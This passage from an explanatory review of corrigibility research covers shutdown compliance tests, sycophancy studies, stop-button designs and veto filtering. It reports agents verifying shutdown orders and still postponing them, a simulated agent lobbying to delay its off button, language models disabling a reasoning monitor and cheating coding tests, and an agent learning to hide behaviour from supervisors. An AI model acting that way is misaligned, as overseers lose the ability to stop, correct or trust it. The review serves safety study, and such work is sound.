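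| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When no check was available, Gemini obeyed 81 per cent of the planted requests, so it hardly distinguished them from genuine ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A test with only genuine requests would therefore make Gemini look much safer than Fable 5. When Fable 5 could check signatures, it complied with practically every genuine request. The comparison between genuine and planted requests is rough, because the genuine ones used six wordings and the planted ones used only the wording that models obeyed most readily.

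Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons agents gave for not complying when a signature check was available. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, or about 1.4 per cent of all responses there. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. Terminal-Bench requests arrived at the end of a tool's output, and some of the suspicion may reflect agents' training to distrust that channel. In SWE-chat, where the request was the user's next message, only about 0.3 per cent of all responses failed to comply and called it suspicious. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the channel may not explain the difference.

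In 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent confirmed the signature and still carried on, which doubt about the sender can't easily explain. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi verified a shutdown request and then postponed it because it hadn't submitted its finished work. Kimi was also told to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, and it took the order as a reason to apply its fix quickly. The non-compliant responses also include less serious failures, such as the 18.5 per cent on SWE-chat in which the agent agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the option to postpone.

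The agents' responses also depended on how far the work had progressed. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 21.6 per cent of requests in the first tenth of a recording and 2.9 per cent in the last tenth, mainly because it called fewer of them suspicious. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Agents also claimed more often that the task was nearly finished towards the end of SWE-bench recordings.

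### When the user is wrong and when the user is right

A model should usually obey an authorised order to stop, but it can be right to reject a factual correction. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user without good reason. A sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer, so researchers also need a test in which the user is right.

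*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases on four small open-weight models. When the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received text supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

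| Model | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 was the least likely to abandon a correct answer, but it also corrected the fewest of its errors. The last two columns show that the models gave less weight to human feedback, because the same text led to 7 to 15 percentage points fewer corrections when framed as the user's opinion than as a reference note. Some difference is reasonable, since a reference note suggests that somebody has checked the claim.

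Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Half of the suggestions in their study corrected a wrong answer from the model, and the other half proposed a wrong answer when the model had been right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of users' suggestions, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Even if every suggestion that Opus 5 adopted from these sources was right, it rejected 46 per cent of the right ones.

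The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a source that seemed credible had more influence than either. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user does not fully explain the models' behavior. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a rival answer more often when a user presents it as a follow-up than when they judge both answers side by side, so the form of the conversation also matters.

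A model's stubbornness can be hard to tell from good judgement even when researchers know the right answers. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) therefore scores stubbornness and sycophancy separately. GPT-5 minimal had a stubbornness score of 0.76 and was the only model tested that did poorly at first and did not change its answer when given the correct information.

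Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether models reconsidered their answers. They asked for the result of a short calculation, then either challenged the answer or repeated the request without a challenge. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points after subtracting the changes it made when the request was only repeated. It showed calculations in 15 per cent of its replies without a challenge and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without redoing the calculation. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

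In *Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, models answering questions in conversation abandoned right answers when challenged without new information, and such challenges did not lead them to correct wrong ones. One possible explanation for the difference is that a model can redo a calculation but may have no way to check a fact it remembers wrongly. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) supports this indirectly, finding that models follow a group of scripted peers most when they can't check an answer independently. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that simulated peers harmed models' answers more when unanimously wrong than they helped when unanimously right. Neither peer study directly shows how models treat a human user.

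### Do models learn when to distrust people?

Several of these results depend on the state, but that alone doesn't show that a model has learned where people are unreliable. Huang and Zhang also asked models for moral verdicts. An opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on questions where a model's own answers varied than on questions where they never did. Any learner should give way more readily when it is unsure, even if it considers the user equally reliable on every question, and it will be hardest to correct when it is confidently wrong.

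Qwen's suspicion of requests early in a task isn't evidence of learned distrust either. Qwen had seen no record of the operator giving mistaken orders, and the tests didn't show what in its training made it suspicious.

Shapira and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely matches the reliability estimates in earlier sections. They told models what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed its wrong suggestions more often when that percentage was higher. This is sensible, because who is probably right in a disagreement depends on both sides' error rates, as in the earlier example of the owner pushing the robot's arm. But the researchers gave the models a single figure for all questions, so the models didn't have to work out where the source tended to be wrong.

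Training can make a model less open to correction. Ordinary preference training tends to make it more open, since raters often favour answers that agree with them, but developers also train models to resist pressure. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained models on examples in which the user challenged a right answer and the model kept it. This training made the models give in less often in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the models also corrected fewer errors when given evidence, in at least one of its two forms.

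The effect was largest for Llama-3.1 on a set of fact-checking questions. The model gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 54 points less often after a reference note and 49 points less often after the user's claim. The note lost at least as much influence as the user's claim, so the model seems to have become less likely to change its answers in general. Instructions can have a similar effect. When Shapira and colleagues told models to resist the user's views, the models also followed trustworthy sources less often, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

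The published results are consistent with models learning to discount human feedback in some states, but none demonstrates it. A direct test would give a model a record of one user who had usually been right about chemistry and usually wrong about law. The user would then correct the model in the same words on both subjects, using questions on which the model was equally confident and equally often wrong. If the model accepted fewer of the legal corrections, the record would be the likely reason. Some of the legal corrections should be right, so that researchers can count how many correct ones the model dismisses.

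## How can a system filter bad feedback and stay correctable?

Any filter for bad feedback will sometimes discard a correct veto, so the system has to stay safe when that happens. The simplest protection is a stop command that the robot always obeys, however unreliable it estimates its owner to be. The robot records what happened, and the learning algorithm later calculates how much the stop should count as evidence of what the owner wants.

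The drawback is that the robot also obeys false alarms. If the penalty for a harmful crossing is 5, a robot that always defers to the warehouse supervisor who raises many false alarms scores about 0.05 less per crossing than one that never waits for her. If the penalty is 100, the deferring robot scores about 4.5 more. A designer who can't tell which penalty is right should therefore make the robot obey if the chance that it is 100 exceeds about 1 per cent.

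Carey's example supports a hard-coded stop, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that some agents can keep learning their task while people interrupt them. These theoretical results suggest a system that always obeys a stop command and decides later how much weight to give the feedback, but this design has not been tested.

### An agent that obeys the button but delays it

A working stop button doesn't help if the agent can keep people from pressing it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. The reward for an electric car is always 1. When people press the button, the agent switches to electric cars. But before then, it can build nine petrol cars per step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people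 to delay pressing the button.

A step of petrol production earns a reward of 20 and a step of electric production earns 10, so the agent gains 10 for each step it delays the button press. Lobbying for one step reduces its reward by 2. If that delays the press by half a step, the agent gains 5 and loses 2, ignoring the discount on later reward. Without lobbying, people would have pressed the button after six steps. When each lobbying action delayed the press by at least 1.5 steps, they never pressed it in the factory's 25-step lifetime.

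When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the button press to 2, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Designers can't reliably find the balancing reward in advance, so Holtman's safety layer makes the agent calculate it when people press the button. Carey's game included similar compensation, but it failed if the robot gained even slightly by avoiding the button.

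Holtman also suggests using the layer as an emergency stop for agents that learn from feedback. Such an agent may gain by manipulating people into changing its instructions, and a change could make it less willing to accept later changes.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the agent's goal so that it has no reason to avoid a stop. The agent gets the option to refuse any update at no cost. An update is a shutdown or a change of goal that people send through a channel the designers have designated. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and refused updates. The new rewards are:

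reward for taking a and refusing updates = Q(s, a, refuse)

reward for taking a and accepting updates = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

Here δ is a small positive bonus. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time, which is the myopic optimisation described earlier.

Suppose a delivery across the yard is worth 10, and an operator stops half the trips. The robot could first cut the cable to the stop button, which costs it 1. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

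| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses and refuses stops | 10 | 10 |
| Crosses and accepts stops | 5 | 10.5 |
| Cuts the cable, then crosses and refuses stops | 9 | 9 |
| Cuts the cable, then crosses and accepts stops | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to stop. If the designers only remove its option to refuse, it cuts the cable, because 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, it crosses and accepts stops. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone stops it, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke a stop.

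Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone sends an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. Blocking the channel must also have a downside for the agent. The robot would cut the cable if it could use it for its delivery, as in Carey's game. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect of pursuing something else.

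In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown order 90 per cent of the time, unless the agent first pushed a button to disable it. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92 per cent of 64 training runs, while a standard agent did so in 8 per cent. An agent that couldn't refuse shutdown orders accepted shutdown in only 2 per cent, because it usually pushed the button first.

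A second experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit. If an agent picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, it accepted an update in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the transformed agent. Forcing an agent to accept correction can teach it to hide the behaviour that people would correct.

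Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt gave the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that the model could disable the monitor, the models disabled it in 73.4 per cent of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1.0 per cent. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of runs, since the transformation doesn't correct a bad goal. None of the prompts simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the test doesn't show that the transformation works better than a plain instruction.

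A commenter on Hudson's blog post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, objected that the agent has to learn Q in a setting where it actually refuses updates, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that starting with a pretrained model would shorten this stage. The post accepts that the agent must refuse some updates during training, but conjectures that the share could fall to zero. Orseau and Armstrong's robot also had to ignore some button presses. If an agent has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing each order, it will refuse three in a row about once in 8,000 attempts.

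The same commenter doubted that the method suits policy-gradient training, which developers use for language models. Hudson answered that a developer could sample several actions, score each one with Q and shift the policy towards the best. The post names two larger weaknesses. The method assumes that the agent chooses actions only for their effects, and there is no strict definition of what counts as creating a new agent, which matters because a correctable agent might build one that isn't correctable.

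The transformed agent doesn't judge whether an update is right, so any filtering has to happen in the channel, where people decide who may send updates and which ones count. The agent may still resist attempts to stop it from outside the channel. In the shutdown experiment, the intended behaviour included disabling a second tile whose shutdown orders were not designated. If the designers of a household robot designate only the stop button, the robot could have a reason to keep its arm out of its owner's reach.

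### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, builds deference into the reward instead. The agent gets five separate scores:

- deference: +1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off
- access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works
- truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, otherwise −1
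- low impact: a penalty for changing what it could still achieve on a range of other goals
- the task: ordinary reward, between −B and B

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. The weights are far enough apart that, for example, no combined gain in truthfulness, low impact and task reward can make up for acting without approval. Benavoli and colleagues also rank shutdown above the task. They point out that this ranking is hard to learn from preference data, because whether the human prefers a shutdown depends on what she has just ordered.

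In practice, an agent would have to learn the scores. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that:

P(failure) ≤ C · ( planning error + 4 × model error ), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact that the fourth score penalises. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how far the weights exceed the minimum gaps.

Larger weights don't make the guarantee arbitrarily strong, because they also magnify errors in the learned scores. Suppose only the deference score is wrong, by at most e. The model error is then α₁·e. By definition, the margins Δ₁ and Δ₂ are smaller than 2α₁, and Δ₃ is smaller than α₁. C is therefore more than 2/α₁, and the bound on the failure rate is more than 8e. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent, the learned deference score has to be within about 0.001 of the correct one, on a scale from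 −1 to 1.

The model also has to be that accurate in every situation. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error. A model that is wrong only about one rare kind of veto could have a tiny mean-squared error but no useful guarantee.

The theorem for several rounds requires each margin to exceed 2·M·γ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B·α₅. Since Δ₃ is less than α₄, and M is more than four times α₄, γ must be below 1/9. Hudson's simulated agents used γ = 0.95. The bound on the failure probability also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round, so it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.05, this factor reaches about 168,000 after five rounds. In a summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi stresses that the failure probability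 grows linearly with the error, which is true of the bound.

A commenter on that summary argued that an agent with strictly ranked goals would in practice pursue only its first goal, because any uncertainty about that goal would outweigh all the lower ones. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores test a single step, so predictions about the distant future don't affect them. The commenter accepted this for the formal model but said the challenge is to build a real AI that is short-sighted in the right way. The paper has no experiments, and Nayebi calls the downsides of applying the method to current language models an open empirical question.

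The result that people benefit from the agent depends on two further assumptions. First, the human must switch the agent off whenever, given what she knows, its action would be worse than stopping. Second, shutdown must be worth at least zero on average, which is not true for a car in a busy lane. The first assumption is demanding because the agent asks about every action. If a robot takes 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes 10 seconds, the approvals would take about 28 hours a day. A person who approves that many requests will probably stop looking closely.

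### When to ask, and whom

A robot can save most of that time by asking only about, say, the least certain 2 per cent of its actions and a random 1 per cent of the rest. For the 10,000 actions, that is about 300 questions, or 50 minutes of work. The random questions are necessary because a robot can be confidently wrong, like the one that mistook keeping coffee away from a person's body for avoiding a laptop.

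The results of *AutoIntervene* and of Merker and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that it helps to involve a person at the right moment and to name the doubtful feature. Neither study tested questions asked after an emergency stop, so the claim that they would help then is an inference.

Suppose the supervisor who raises many false alarms has vetoed a crossing. The robot has stopped, which is worth 0, and the probability that crossing would cause harm is one in seven. The robot asks a second person whether it may continue. The table gives the expected value of asking, assuming that a harmless crossing is worth 1 and asking carries no penalty.

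| Second person | Harm costs 5 | Harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes 95% of harmful and 30% of harmless crossings | 0.56 | 0 |
| Vetoes 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless crossings | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Watches through the same faulty camera and always agrees with the first | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the second person's permission lowers the probability of harm to 1.2 per cent. That is still above the limit of 1 per cent that applies when harm counts as a loss of 100, so the robot should stay where it is and there was no point in asking. In the second row, permission lowers the probability to 0.8 per cent, just under the limit. The robot should therefore ask whoever is more accurate in this situation or can see something the first person couldn't. To choose well, it has to estimate each person's reliability in each kind of situation, which is hard for rare events.

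### Discounting approvals more than vetoes

People often fail to object because they didn't notice anything, whereas a veto usually means that they did. In the earlier example of the owner who stopped three of ten trips over her laptop, the policy-shaping formula made the robot almost certain that the route was good, because it treats silence and a stop as equally strong evidence. Suppose instead that she stops 30 per cent of bad trips and 5 per cent of good ones. With even odds at the start, the odds that the route is good are:

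(0.95/0.70)⁷ × (0.05/0.30)³ ≈ 0.039

The probability is now about 4 per cent. To reach this answer, the robot needs only separate error rates for approvals and vetoes, with no special caution.

A designer can also give vetoes extra weight, because a missed harm is worse than a wasted trip. Suppose three people independently label 1,000 proposed crossings, 50 of them harmful, and the robot later uses the labels when nobody is watching. Each person wrongly vetoes 10 per cent of the harmless crossings.

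| Harmful crossings each person misses | Rule for allowing a crossing | Harmful crossings allowed | Harmless crossings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Majority approves | 10.8 | 27 |
| 30% | All three approve | 1.4 | 257 |
| 5% | Majority approves | 0.36 | 27 |
| 5% | All three approve | 0.006 | 257 |

The stricter rule blocks about 231 more harmless crossings. If people miss 30 per cent of the harmful crossings, the rule is worthwhile when one harmful crossing does more damage than about 24 harmless ones do good. If they miss only 5 per cent, that figure rises to about 650. Giving vetoes extra weight is therefore most useful where people miss many harmful crossings.

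Too much caution can stop the robot from doing anything useful, as it did with Pronovost and colleagues' simulated lander, which never landed. One overcautious person could also permanently close the yard to the robot. The separate error rates and the stricter rule are both inferred from earlier results, and a designer would have to measure how often people miss hazards before choosing between them.

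### Reviewing interruptions and discarded feedback

Vetoes that carry extra weight need a way to expire if they were wrong. After each interruption, people who weren't under pressure could watch the recording and decide whether the stop was right and what it was about, with the option to answer that they can't tell. Since a successful veto prevents the harm, a recording that ends safely isn't evidence of a false alarm, so the reviewers need other camera angles or a simulation of what would have happened next. They shouldn't see the robot's own estimate before they decide, because they may just agree with it.

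The best evidence for such reviews is Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, in which a short review of the training labels greatly reduced deaths in the game. However, those deaths are easy to recognise, and reviews of real emergencies would take longer and leave more cases unresolved.

The designers should also keep everything the filter discards and report it by type. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, a breakdown by type would show that the 50 labels the filter removed included all 20 vetoes, whereas the total alone would look harmless.

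A few vetoes are enough to trigger the alarm. If the filter treated vetoes like ordinary labels, it would discard every veto in a set of three only about once in 37,000 times.

The report only works if the designers have chosen the right types of feedback to count separately. If they counted the vetoes among several hundred routine corrections, the share discarded might look normal. A person should therefore also read a random sample of the discarded feedback. In the example, a sample of ten from the 50 discarded labels would include at least one veto 99.7 per cent of the time. The case for this audit is also an inference, but the audit takes little work, and Ma and colleagues found the same kind of failure in medical images when they checked each class separately, even though overall accuracy had improved.
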